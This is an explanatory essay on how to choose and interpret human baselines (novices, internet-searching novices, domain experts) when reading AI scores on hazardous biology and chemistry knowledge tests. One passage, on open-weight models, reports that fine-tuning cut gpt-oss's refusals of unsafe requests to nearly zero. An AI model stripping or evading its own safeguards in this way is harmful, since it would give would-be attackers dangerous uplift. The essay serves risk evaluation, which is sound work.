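# Choosing human baselines for interpreting AI scores on hazardous-knowledge tests

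## What hazardous-knowledge tests measure and why a score needs a comparison

A hazardous-knowledge test is a set of questions whose answers serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, usually through biology, chemistry or attacks on computer systems. AI developers give these questions to their language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and publish many of the results in documents called model cards or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, notes that several leading companies use the results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

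xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4.1, a chatbot model released in November 2025, correctly answered 87% of the questions in the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same questions. It would be unremarkable if a bright secondary-school student could match it, but more significant if working virologists got half the questions wrong.

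xAI did print a second number beside the first: a human baseline of 61%. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same test under stated conditions. So the model was 26 points ahead of some people, and the next thing to ask is which people. xAI took its baselines from earlier studies of experts, and warned that they probably understate what specialists can do when a question falls squarely in their own area.

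Other rows of the same table show how poorly raw scores rank a model's abilities. Grok 4.1 got 79% on a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, the same as the human baseline. It got a lower score on a virology test, 61%, but that was far above the human baseline of 22%.

Some developers have published no human scores. Google DeepMind, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model had improved on each test but not whether the improvement mattered. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added expert scores from other publications and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The paper notes that on one test the experts had answered a harder version of the questions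 than the model had, which shows that a comparison needs to match the test as well as the people.

### The main tests

WMDP is the most general of the tests in common use. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described 4,157 four-option questions, each with one right answer: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemical security. The published version has 3,668. Anyone can download the questions, so their writers could not ask directly about the most dangerous material. They asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it, and had domain experts flag anything sensitive for removal.

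Li and colleagues checked whether a test built this way still tracks the dangerous material by using 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers trained the models to forget hazardous knowledge. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, though two models are a small sample.

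As a proxy, WMDP provides better evidence that a model is not dangerous than that it is. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. But a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is narrower and more practical. It asks the test-taker to work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, and it comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and that 322 remained after review, editing and trials on non-experts. Of these, 221 include an image, so a model that reads only text can attempt the other 101. xAI used only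 text questions for its VCT score.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a large study of what untrained people can do with AI help, used two related tests alongside VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical problem-solving in work with organisms that infect people, including interpreting experimental results. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers basic laboratory techniques, troubleshooting and quantitative skills.

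LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests the ordinary skills of a research biologist, such as recalling the literature, reading figures and tables, searching databases, fixing protocols and handling DNA sequences. Its questions are not about weapons, but developers include it because someone attempting harm would need many of the same skills. They often report its parts separately, under names such as ProtocolQA (the failed-procedure questions on which Grok 4.1 equalled the human baseline) and FigQA, so "a LAB-Bench score" can refer to different abilities.

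All of these tests are done at a desk, so someone who picks the right explanation for a failed experiment has not shown that they could run the experiment.

### Answer formats and chance levels

The tests use three kinds of question. On a single-choice question, the test-taker picks one answer from a short list. On a multiple-response question, the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list, and no others, to get the question right. On an open-ended question, the test-taker answers in their own words, and a person or another AI model marks the answer against a rubric.

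The formats differ in what a test-taker can get by luck. The chance level of a test is the score that random guessing would get, and it is the lowest comparison any score has to beat. For a single-choice question with four options it is one in four, or 25%. This is the floor for WMDP, and it makes a middling score less impressive than it looks. Suppose, as a rough model, that a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected score *s* is then

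*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

Grok 4.1's score of 87% gives a *k* of about 83%, and the human baseline of 61% gives 48%, so the gap grows from 26 points to about 35. These figures are approximate because real test-takers can often rule out an option or two before they guess, but they show how lucky guesses narrow the gap between scores.

Random guessing succeeds much less often on multiple-response questions. Each statement is either true or false, so *n* statements allow 2ⁿ patterns of answers, and only one earns the mark. A test-taker who tosses a coin for each statement therefore succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. Questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues had between 4 and 10 statements, so the chance level ranged from 1/16 (about 6%) with four statements to 1/1,024 (about 0.1%) with ten. Knowing that at least one statement must be true raises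 the chance level on a four-statement question only slightly, from 1/16 to 1/15.

A score of 30% is hardly better than guessing on WMDP, but it is nearly five times the chance level on a multiple-response test, even if every question has only four statements. Blind guessing earns practically nothing on an open-ended question, though the score also depends on the marker's judgement.

| Test | Subject | Usual format | Chance level |
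|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Knowledge bordering on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Single-choice, four options | 25% |
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | Multiple-response (single-choice and open-ended versions exist) | About 6% for four statements, 0.1% for ten |
| HPCT | Practical work with human pathogens | Multiple-response | As for VCT |
| MBCT | Laboratory techniques in molecular biology | Multiple-response | As for VCT |
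| LAB-Bench | General skills of biology research | Single-choice | One divided by the number of options |

### Three groups of people, three questions

A score above chance shows that a model has some of the knowledge tested. Whether it has enough to matter depends on what people already know or can easily find out. Evaluators commonly use three comparisons to judge this.

The simplest comparison is with novices, people with little or no training in the field tested, who answer without consulting any sources. It shows whether the model knows more than a layperson. This is a low bar, because almost anyone planning a difficult technical project would look things up.

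Internet-only novices are allowed to search the web but not to use an AI model. If they can match the model's score, the model may add little beyond convenience. This baseline is used to test whether the model offers something the web does not, and the result can depend on how long the novices have and how well they search.

Domain experts have advanced training and practical experience in the field tested. Comparing a model with them helps assess whether it could replace a specialist whom a would-be attacker would otherwise have to recruit. The experts may also have internet access. Zhang et al. compared their novices with experts who could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

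A hypothetical model scores 50% on a single-choice test on which novices score 30%, novices with internet access 55%, and domain experts 70%. The model does much better than unaided novices, slightly worse than novices with internet access, and much worse than experts. It would be true to say in a press release that the model "beats humans", even though a critic could correctly point out that novices with a search engine do better.

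None of these comparisons directly measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already have. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues gave novices the same tasks under two conditions, with access to AI models and with only the internet, and compared the results. A model's own test score doesn't measure how well people use the model. People may fail to draw out what a model knows, or may combine it with other sources and do better than the model would alone, and the study found cases of both. Comparing a model's score with that of internet-only novices is a substitute that takes less work than such a trial, but the two can give different results.

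### A threshold that depends on the comparison

The choice of comparison matters most where a developer has promised to act on the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the capability levels at which the company must add safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what novices could get otherwise, which OpenAI defines as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model at this level needs strong security controls, and OpenAI must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

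Of the three human baselines, internet-only novices come closest to this definition. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI defines a novice as someone with "a basic relevant technical background", which is more than a layperson has. Experts appear in the definition of the next level, "Critical", which a model can reach by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

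Neither definition mentions a test score. Scores serve as evidence of whether a model meets the threshold, but they are hard to interpret because the threshold concerns novices, while most published human baselines come from experts. Reed and colleagues suggest that expert scores can serve as a natural cutoff, with risk ruled out for models that fall below it. This reasoning has some force for tests that only a specialist could pass. However, a novice can benefit from help that is below expert level. A model that is worse than a virologist but much better than an afternoon of searching could provide real uplift, and the expert baseline would not reveal it.

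OpenAI no longer reserves the "High" level for its largest systems. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the company treats all three models in that 2026 family as High in biological and chemical risk, including the two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna.

### Why small open-weight models make the question pressing

OpenAI controls the running of Terra and Luna, so it can put filters in front of them, watch for misuse and withdraw them. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because deleting the original file does not remove the copies. A small open-weight model also runs on modest hardware, out of the developer's sight. McCaslin and colleagues likewise say that good reporting is especially critical for open-weight releases, which are often irreversible.

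Safeguards trained into a model can also be removed once its weights are released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and it could still do as well on a general science test. Li and colleagues developed a method for making models forget hazardous material, but acknowledged that it did not stop people from teaching an open model the same material again.

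Because so little can be done after release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases to what they call differential harm, the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. Assessing it requires comparing what someone could do with the new model to what they could already do with a search engine or existing open models.

In 2024 Li and colleagues measured Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), at 65.5% on WMDP biology. That is above the 61% human baseline that xAI later published beside Grok 4.1's score, although the two groups may not have used exactly the same questions. Either a small model from 2023 already had more knowledge of hazardous biology than experts, or the 61% comes from people whose performance is a poor guide to what a specialist can do. The developer of a small open-weight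 model has to work out which is true before releasing it.

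## Novices with and without internet search

A baseline from people who know little about the subject is the easiest to collect, because almost anyone qualifies. Its value depends on who took the test and whether they could look things up.

### Who counts as a novice

A novice is someone without training in the field being tested, so the same person can be a novice on one set of questions and a specialist on another.

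Zhang and colleagues' participants included a film graduate and graduates in English, communications and creative writing. A film graduate is clearly a novice in virology but lacks the technical background that OpenAI's definition of a novice assumes. A baseline from film graduates could therefore make a model look more useful than it would be to the people OpenAI has in mind.

A computer scientist is a novice in virology, but not on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Some biology tests also involve writing code, which gives programmers an advantage unrelated to biology. Labels like "non-STEM" (outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics) do not reliably exclude people with computing backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues used that label for a group that included a computer science student and someone who had studied computer networking.

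Biology undergraduates are harder to classify. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) described a laboratory trial of AI help that was open to anyone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in a short list of techniques. Half of the 153 participants came from the biological sciences. The limit on hands-on experience makes sense for a trial of practical skills, which students do not pick up from lectures. It would work badly for a written test, because a third-year student who has never grown cells may well have passed an exam on how to do it. That student is a novice at laboratory work but not on a test of basic molecular biology, and would be a borderline case on a virology test.

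A chemist answering virology questions may know no virology but can read a scientific paper, judge whether a source is reliable and spot a badly designed experiment. These skills matter most when the test-taker can search the web, because many search results are written for specialists. Chemists fit the definition of a novice here, but it is better to report their scores separately, as those of skilled non-experts. Averaging them with the scores of film graduates would describe neither group.

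Researchers must also decide how to check participants' backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts, and one participant mentioned past laboratory work when explaining how they had answered a LAB-Bench question without AI. Hong and colleagues gave participants a 30-point survey of biology experience, and 84% scored 10 or below. Publishing results like these lets readers judge how inexperienced the novices were.

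### Why beating unaided novices shows little

Hazardous-knowledge tests are meant to require specialist knowledge, so their writers often discard questions that outsiders can answer. SecureBio, for example, tested its VCT questions on non-experts before choosing the final set. A novice with no sources to consult can do little on such a test except guess and rule out the occasional implausible option.

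In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who could search the web scored 5.1% on VCT, close to the chance level for a four-statement question. Novices without web access are unlikely to do better.

If unaided novices scored 28% on a four-option test and a model scored 40%, the correction for guessing described earlier would put the share of answers known at about 4% for the novices and 20% for the model. The model would clearly outscore the novices but still lack about four-fifths of the knowledge tested.

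An unaided baseline is more useful as a check on the test itself. If laypeople score 50% on four-option questions without help, then either the wording gives answers away or the questions can be answered without specialist knowledge. Either way, a high score from a model would be less worrying than it looks.

An internet-only baseline better shows what a model adds to the tools people already have. For this reason, Hong and colleagues aimed to let their comparison group use the websites a novice could reach in real life. This baseline takes longer to collect, though, since a person who is searching may need an hour for a question that an unaided novice would guess at in a minute.

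### GPQA and the skilled non-expert

The best-known early example of this comparison is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a general science test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. It has no special focus on hazardous knowledge. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), domain experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry and designed them to be hard to answer by searching the web. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

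These non-experts were much like the chemist answering virology questions. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a commentary on the test, describes them as PhD candidates from other fields who had an incentive to do well. With a correction for guessing, they knew or found about 12% of the answers, compared with 53% for the experts. So on these questions, clever and motivated outsiders who searched for half an hour still did far worse than people trained in the field.

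However, the non-experts' 34% is not a general measure of what skilled people can find online, because the questions were designed to be too hard for them. The selection is even stronger in GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond around the time of the test's release. That score is not directly comparable with the non-experts' 34%, which comes from the full set. Non-experts would almost certainly have scored lower on Diamond, since its questions were chosen partly because they had answered them incorrectly.

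GPQA no longer separates the leading models. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed a top score of 95.45% for that subset, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. GPQA's lasting contribution is its comparison with capable people from outside the field who have a search engine and enough time to use it.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

A February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues provides the fullest set of scores on misuse-related biology tests for novices who had only the internet. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran it with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. The study covered 10 tasks from eight tests, with these novices as the control group.

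Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked through the question-and-answer tests over two months, alternating between the two conditions from one task to the next. Because the same people supplied both scores, a difference between the conditions could not simply reflect one group being cleverer than the other. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and experience programming in Python took on the longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, and most did only one task.

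The time limits were generous. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each question on VCT, HPCT, MBCT and LAB-Bench, and four to six hours on two tests with written answers. They had up to five hours for each coding task and up to 13 for a long virology task. Every 30 minutes, they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

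Controls could use web search and other ordinary sources, but not AI models. Google now places AI-written summaries above many search results, so controls had to switch to its "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. The AI group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could also use a Google research tool to generate one detailed report an hour.

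The researchers also tested the models alone and collected scores from experts. The table shows results for three tests that had expert scores. A dash marks a score that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Test | Internet-only novices | Novices with AI | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

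With AI, novices scored about five times as high on VCT and four times as high on HPCT, beating the experts on both, but experts still scored higher on MBCT. The models alone scored almost twice as high on MBCT as the novices using them, so the novices did not make full use of the models. The same happened on LAB-Bench, where the models scored 60.5% alone and the novices using them scored 42.2%.

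On the multiple-response tests, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a participant would need to add or remove to reach the right answer. The AI group was closer at every checkpoint, so all-or-nothing marking does not explain the gap between the two conditions.

The controls' notes help explain why searching did so little for them. One had trouble with HPCT because the sources were "far too complex for me to understand". Another described having to search through papers and articles with no background knowledge to guide the search. Extra time did not help much either, as the controls' scores stayed largely flat between checkpoints. They were also overconfident, scoring only about 35% on average when they said they were 100% confident.

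As a human baseline, the control scores are the most durable part of the study, because a newer model would probably raise the AI group's scores but would not change what people achieved without AI. The 61% that xAI reported for Grok 4.1 on VCT can be compared with both the control group's 5.1% and an expert score, although xAI used only the text questions.

### What the figure of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls. It would be easy to take this to mean that they got 4.16 times as many answers right, but the figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

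odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Statistically adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The odds at 5% accuracy are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or about 18%. This matches the reported accuracy, allowing for rounding.

The two ratios are fairly close here because the controls scored so low, but the gap between them grows as the control score rises. If controls had scored 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would put the AI group at about 81%, only 1.6 times as high. Multiplying the 50% accuracy by 4.16 would give an impossible 208%.

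The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. With a control accuracy of 5%, that range corresponds to AI-assisted accuracy of about 12% to 27%. The low end is more than double the control score, but even at the high end, novices would answer nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong. The two accuracy figures, 5% and 17%, therefore summarize the result better than the ratio does.

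### Few participants, unequal time and public questions

Ten people produced all the novice scores on the question-and-answer tests. The study assigned two participants to each of 60 VCT questions. If the attempts split evenly between the conditions, the control score of 5.1% comes from about three correct answers out of 60. Treating those 60 attempts as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 2% to 14%, but the true uncertainty is larger because attempts by the same person tend to resemble each other. The AI group's 27.7% is well outside that range, so the gap is fairly certain to be real. The size of the control score is less certain, and a developer whose model scored 10% on VCT could not safely conclude that it had beaten novices with a search engine.

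The ten were also unusual in ways that could have raised or lowered the scores. Most were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard search. Some participants in the study had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better than most novices at using them. Alternating between conditions may also have raised scores without AI, since what a participant learned from AI on one question could help on the next.

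The comparison with experts has a different problem. Novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, three to six times as long as the 15 to 30 minutes experts had. AI-assisted novices beat experts on VCT by 27.7% to 22.2%. Some novices will have stopped early, but the experts might have closed that 5.5-point gap with an extra hour. It would be safer to conclude that AI-assisted novices did about as well as experts who had much less time.

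Some comparisons in the study remain valid despite the unequal time limits. Both groups of novices had the same limits, so time cannot explain the difference that AI made. The internet-only novices scored far below the experts on VCT and HPCT despite having more time, and the gap would probably have been wider if the experts had also had 90 minutes.

Some participants also found test questions online. Two of the tests, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are public. The researchers ended data collection early for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many academic fields. They continued with LAB-Bench, where participants could find few of the questions, and asked people not to look at the answers.

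This casts some doubt on one of the study's more surprising results. Novices with AI beat the models alone most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. That may be right, but people who had come across the answers would also have scored higher than a model working alone. This problem is less likely to affect the VCT and HPCT scores, because the leak the researchers reported involved only the two public tests.

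An internet-only baseline on WMDP would have a serious problem because anyone can download the whole test. Novices who found the file could score close to 100% without learning any biology. An evaluator would have to block the sites that host the test, or write new questions of the same kind and give them to both the novices and the model.

### When the controls had the key paper

AI gave no measurable advantage on the long virology task, in which 15 people across the two conditions worked through six linked design problems on a computer. Controls scored 58.2% and the AI group scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

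On this test, unlike the others, the researchers gave everyone the published paper describing the method behind the task and two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to understand one document rather than search for the right literature. Scale AI likewise says supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of AI. One control participant similarly noted that an AI model seemed less necessary than on other tasks because there was less information to find and summarise.

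If this is right, AI helped novices on the other tests largely by finding the relevant material and explaining it in words they could follow. Scores in an internet-only baseline would also depend heavily on whether novices happen to find the right source. A would-be attacker who already had a good reading list or a knowledgeable friend would gain less from a model than the VCT scores suggest.

The evidence for this is weak, though. With seven or eight people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The participants had technical backgrounds, so they may have coped with a specialist paper better than the film graduate would have. The AI group was significantly ahead on one of the six parts, and the controls were ahead on three. A better test would give the key paper to a randomly chosen half of the controls and leave the other half to search for it.

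The models' own scores on this task cannot be fairly compared with either group's. The models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves, which they consistently did. Two of the four refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The instructions for human participants also left out a requirement covered by three of the ten marking criteria on the final part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven and the models on all ten.

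### What a search condition must fix

"Internet access" can describe very different conditions. Hong and colleagues describe their rules in more detail than most because their laboratory trial had an internet-only control group. The trial found no significant difference between groups in how many people completed the main set of tasks. The table compares Hong and colleagues' rules with those of Zhang and colleagues.

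| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 minutes to 13 hours a task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Sources | Web search and other ordinary sources | Listed types of site, including open-access databases and textbooks |
| AI search summaries | Participants switch to the "Web" tab | Firewalls block them |
| Checks on AI use | Logs of the study's own AI platform | Firewalls, activity tracking and an exit survey |
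| Pay | Hourly, with no bonus for performance | Hourly, with a bonus for completing the study |

Every human group in the comparison should have the same time limit, and evaluators should report both the time allowed and the time people spent. Scores at regular checkpoints are also useful. If novices are still improving when time runs out, the baseline is too low. If their scores have levelled off, as they largely did for the controls in Zhang and colleagues' study, another hour of the same kind of searching would probably add little. Another month might add more, since someone with a month could take a course.

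Access to paywalled papers can matter as much as time. A student with a university library login can read journal articles that the public would have to pay for, so two novices with the same training and search engine may have access to very different material. Hong and colleagues listed preprint servers, open-access databases and open-access textbooks among the permitted sources. A rule like this gives everyone access to the same sources, but it may understate what a determined person could obtain. Evaluators could instead provide journal access to everyone, which would give a higher and more cautious baseline, and either choice is defensible if the report states it.

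AI-written search results are harder to keep out than they used to be. Participants can be asked to use the "Web" tab, but they may forget, so blocking AI summaries with a firewall is more reliable. Neither method removes web pages written with an AI model, which may contain the help that the control group is supposed to lack. For a comparison with the tools of 2021, as in OpenAI's framework, the cleanest solution would be to have novices search a stored copy of the web from that year, but this would be expensive and would also remove human-written material published since then. A cheaper option is to record which pages participants used and check the ones they relied on for correct answers.

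Participants can cheat by using a forbidden AI model, finding the answers or getting help from another person. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but said they could not rule out use elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the network and the devices they supplied, but 4 of the 76 people in their internet-only group still reported occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since some people may not have admitted to breaking the rules.

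To prevent outside help, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. This makes the baseline easier to interpret, because a single reply from a virologist could raise a novice's score to an expert's level. The restrictions also make the baseline less realistic, because a real attacker could ask questions on a forum.

Paying novices for correct answers would make them more like a motivated attacker, but it would also give them more reason to secretly use an AI model or look up leaked answers. GPQA gave its non-experts an incentive to do well, whereas Zhang and colleagues relied partly on the lack of one to discourage cheating. Such bonuses are safest when the questions are unpublished and the novices' devices are supervised.

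## Who counts as a domain expert and how experts are recruited

Expert baselines cost more to collect than novice ones because few people qualify and their time is expensive. They are also harder to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues note that "expert" is open to wide interpretation and can cover expertise with little relevance to the threat in question.

### Whose help an attacker lacks

A common standard is a doctorate plus some practical experience. For *ABC-Bench*, a SecureBio test of three computer-based tasks in molecular biology, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) required recruits to have a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, at least a year of work in molecular biology or cloning (joining and copying pieces of DNA), and two years of programming in Python.

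Many recent graduates would qualify as domain experts. A novice working alone could still gain a lot from a graduate's help, since a graduate can follow a protocol, spot a basic mistake and explain what a paper means. This is probably the first kind of help an untrained attacker lacks. But a graduate does not learn to grow viruses from a year of cloning, so on a virology test the same graduate may be closer to a skilled non-expert than to a virologist.

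A specialist who answers only questions from their own sub-field is a much tougher baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that the original VCT study used this baseline, and that the leading model outscored 94% of the virologists even within their sub-areas. An attacker would need such a specialist when stuck on a step that general training does not cover. A project that spans several fields would need several specialists, and anyone the attacker approached could go to the police.

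Industry scientists often know things that academics do not, such as how to make a process work reliably with ordinary equipment. An attacker who understood the theory but could not get results would value this knowledge. A written test drawn from research papers might not measure it at all, so an industry scientist could score below a recent PhD and still be the more useful recruit. Liu and colleagues accepted equivalent industry experience in place of a PhD. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio test of protein design with specialised AI tools, accepted five years of equivalent experience.

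People who have worked on weapons have knowledge that an attacker could not easily get from a library or an ordinary biologist. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people could qualify as technical experts through specific weapons expertise, advanced study toward a relevant PhD or, for the radiological and nuclear parts, decades of technical work at nuclear reactors. A separate group of operational experts included people who had typically spent ten years or more in military, intelligence or police work.

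These experts graded attack plans written by people with little training, some of whom had used a model, rather than taking a test themselves. Grading is probably a better use of weapons specialists than serving as a baseline, because public tests such as WMDP exclude the most dangerous material by design. A weapons specialist might do no better than an ordinary biologist on the questions that remain.

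The standard can also shift within a single study. Gupta and colleagues asked their graders whether the model's instructions reached expert level, defined as that of an educator with a PhD and experience teaching technical subjects to non-experts. On their scale, help at the level of a PhD student was only "Near Expert", but an advanced PhD student could serve as a grader. The emphasis on teaching makes sense because an untrained attacker needs someone who can explain the material as well as know it, though an expert's score on a hazardous-knowledge test does not measure the ability to explain.

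Degrees are only a rough guide to who will do well. In the baseline group for *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, 74.4% held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. *SciPredict* also matched each person's area of expertise to the questions they answered. On a hazardous-knowledge test, this matching may well matter more than the degree. A technician who has grown one kind of cell for ten years would probably beat a professor of ecology on a question about growing those cells.

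### When the choice of experts changes the verdict

Cai and colleagues reported their experts' scores, which run from 0 to 1, separately by level of experience. All 11 experts had a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant field and could program in Python. Seven also had hands-on experience with protein design tools or similar software, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each expert planned a design project, used a tool to generate designs, and chose the best from a set of finished designs.

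| Task | Minimum qualifications (4 people) | Hands-on experience (7 people) | All 11 experts | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Generating designs | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

On the second task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts with minimum qualifications, lost to those with hands-on experience and tied with the group as a whole. A developer could have truthfully reported any one of these results.

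The difference between the two groups of experts is much less certain than the table suggests. The score of 0.72 has a standard error of 0.24, which is larger than the gap of 0.22 between the groups. Three scores of 0.96 and one of zero would produce these figures, so a single person's failure could explain the whole gap. On the other two tasks, the model outscored both groups. The definition of an expert matters most when the human and model scores are close.

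### Where the published expert scores come from

xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 brings together seven expert scores in biology and chemistry. The company cites five earlier works for its human baselines but does not say which score comes from which. Four of the five introduced tests that appear in the card, and the scores for VCT, BioLP-Bench and LAB-Bench most likely come from the papers that introduced them.

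The VCT score of 22% is the best documented. It comes from virologists who had not seen the questions before, could search the internet and, according to Zhang and colleagues, were compared within their own sub-areas. That makes it the closest of the seven to a true specialist baseline. The marking was all-or-nothing, so the low score does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about virology.

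The origin of the WMDP scores, 61% for biology and 43% for chemistry, is less clear. The fifth work xAI cites is *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2025 report by Sunishchal Dev and colleagues from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND did not create any of the tests in xAI's table, so xAI most likely cites the report as the source of the WMDP scores. This is less certain for the chemistry score, because the report's title mentions only biology. xAI doesn't say how many people the two scores are based on or what qualifications they had.

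These gaps matter because the scores are surprisingly low. After the correction for guessing, 61% corresponds to knowing about 48% of the biology answers, and 43% to knowing about 24% of the chemistry answers. It seems unlikely that working chemists would know so little about their own speciality. Such a low score would be more plausible if they had answered questions from across the whole test without looking anything up.

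A hypothetical example shows how a broad test can pull down specialists' scores. Suppose that experts score 85% on questions in their own area and 50% on the rest, and that 30% of the questions fall in their own area. Their average would be

0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 50% = 60.5%,

which is almost the same as the published 61%. A small model that scored 65.5%, as Zephyr-7B did, would then beat the average expert while falling nearly 20 points short of each expert in their own area. The published baseline would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to what a specialist can do.

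BioLP-Bench, which Igor Ivanov introduced in 2024, requires test-takers to find and correct mistakes in common laboratory protocols, and an AI model marks the answers. Experts scored 38% and Grok 4.1 scored 37%.

Experts clearly outscored AI models on only a few tests, some of them in LAB-Bench. On its questions about reading scientific figures, experts scored 77% and Grok 4.1 scored 34%. Biologists in every sub-field read figures constantly, so the experts' score here probably depends less than most scores do on which biologists took the test.

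The human score of 60% on LAB-Bench's cloning scenarios is a weaker reference point. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor test whose team includes several of LAB-Bench's creators, reports that models have since passed the human level, but notes that the original paper attached caveats to this human evaluation. Many of the questions were easier with specialised software, so an expert's score could depend on whether they had their usual tools.

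| Test | Expert score | Grok 4.1 | Probable source of the expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 61% | The original VCT study |
| WMDP biology | 61% | 87% | RAND |
| WMDP chemistry | 43% | 84% | Possibly RAND |
| BioLP-Bench | 38% | 37% | Ivanov |
| LAB-Bench, failed procedures | 79% | 79% | The original LAB-Bench study |
| LAB-Bench, reading figures | 77% | 34% | The original LAB-Bench study |
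| LAB-Bench, cloning scenarios | 60% | 46% | The original LAB-Bench study |

### How SecureBio recruited experts for ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench is a useful example of recruitment because Liu and colleagues describe what they did and what they would change. They set minimum qualifications and then checked applicants' résumés. Cai and colleagues also checked publications, which are harder to exaggerate.

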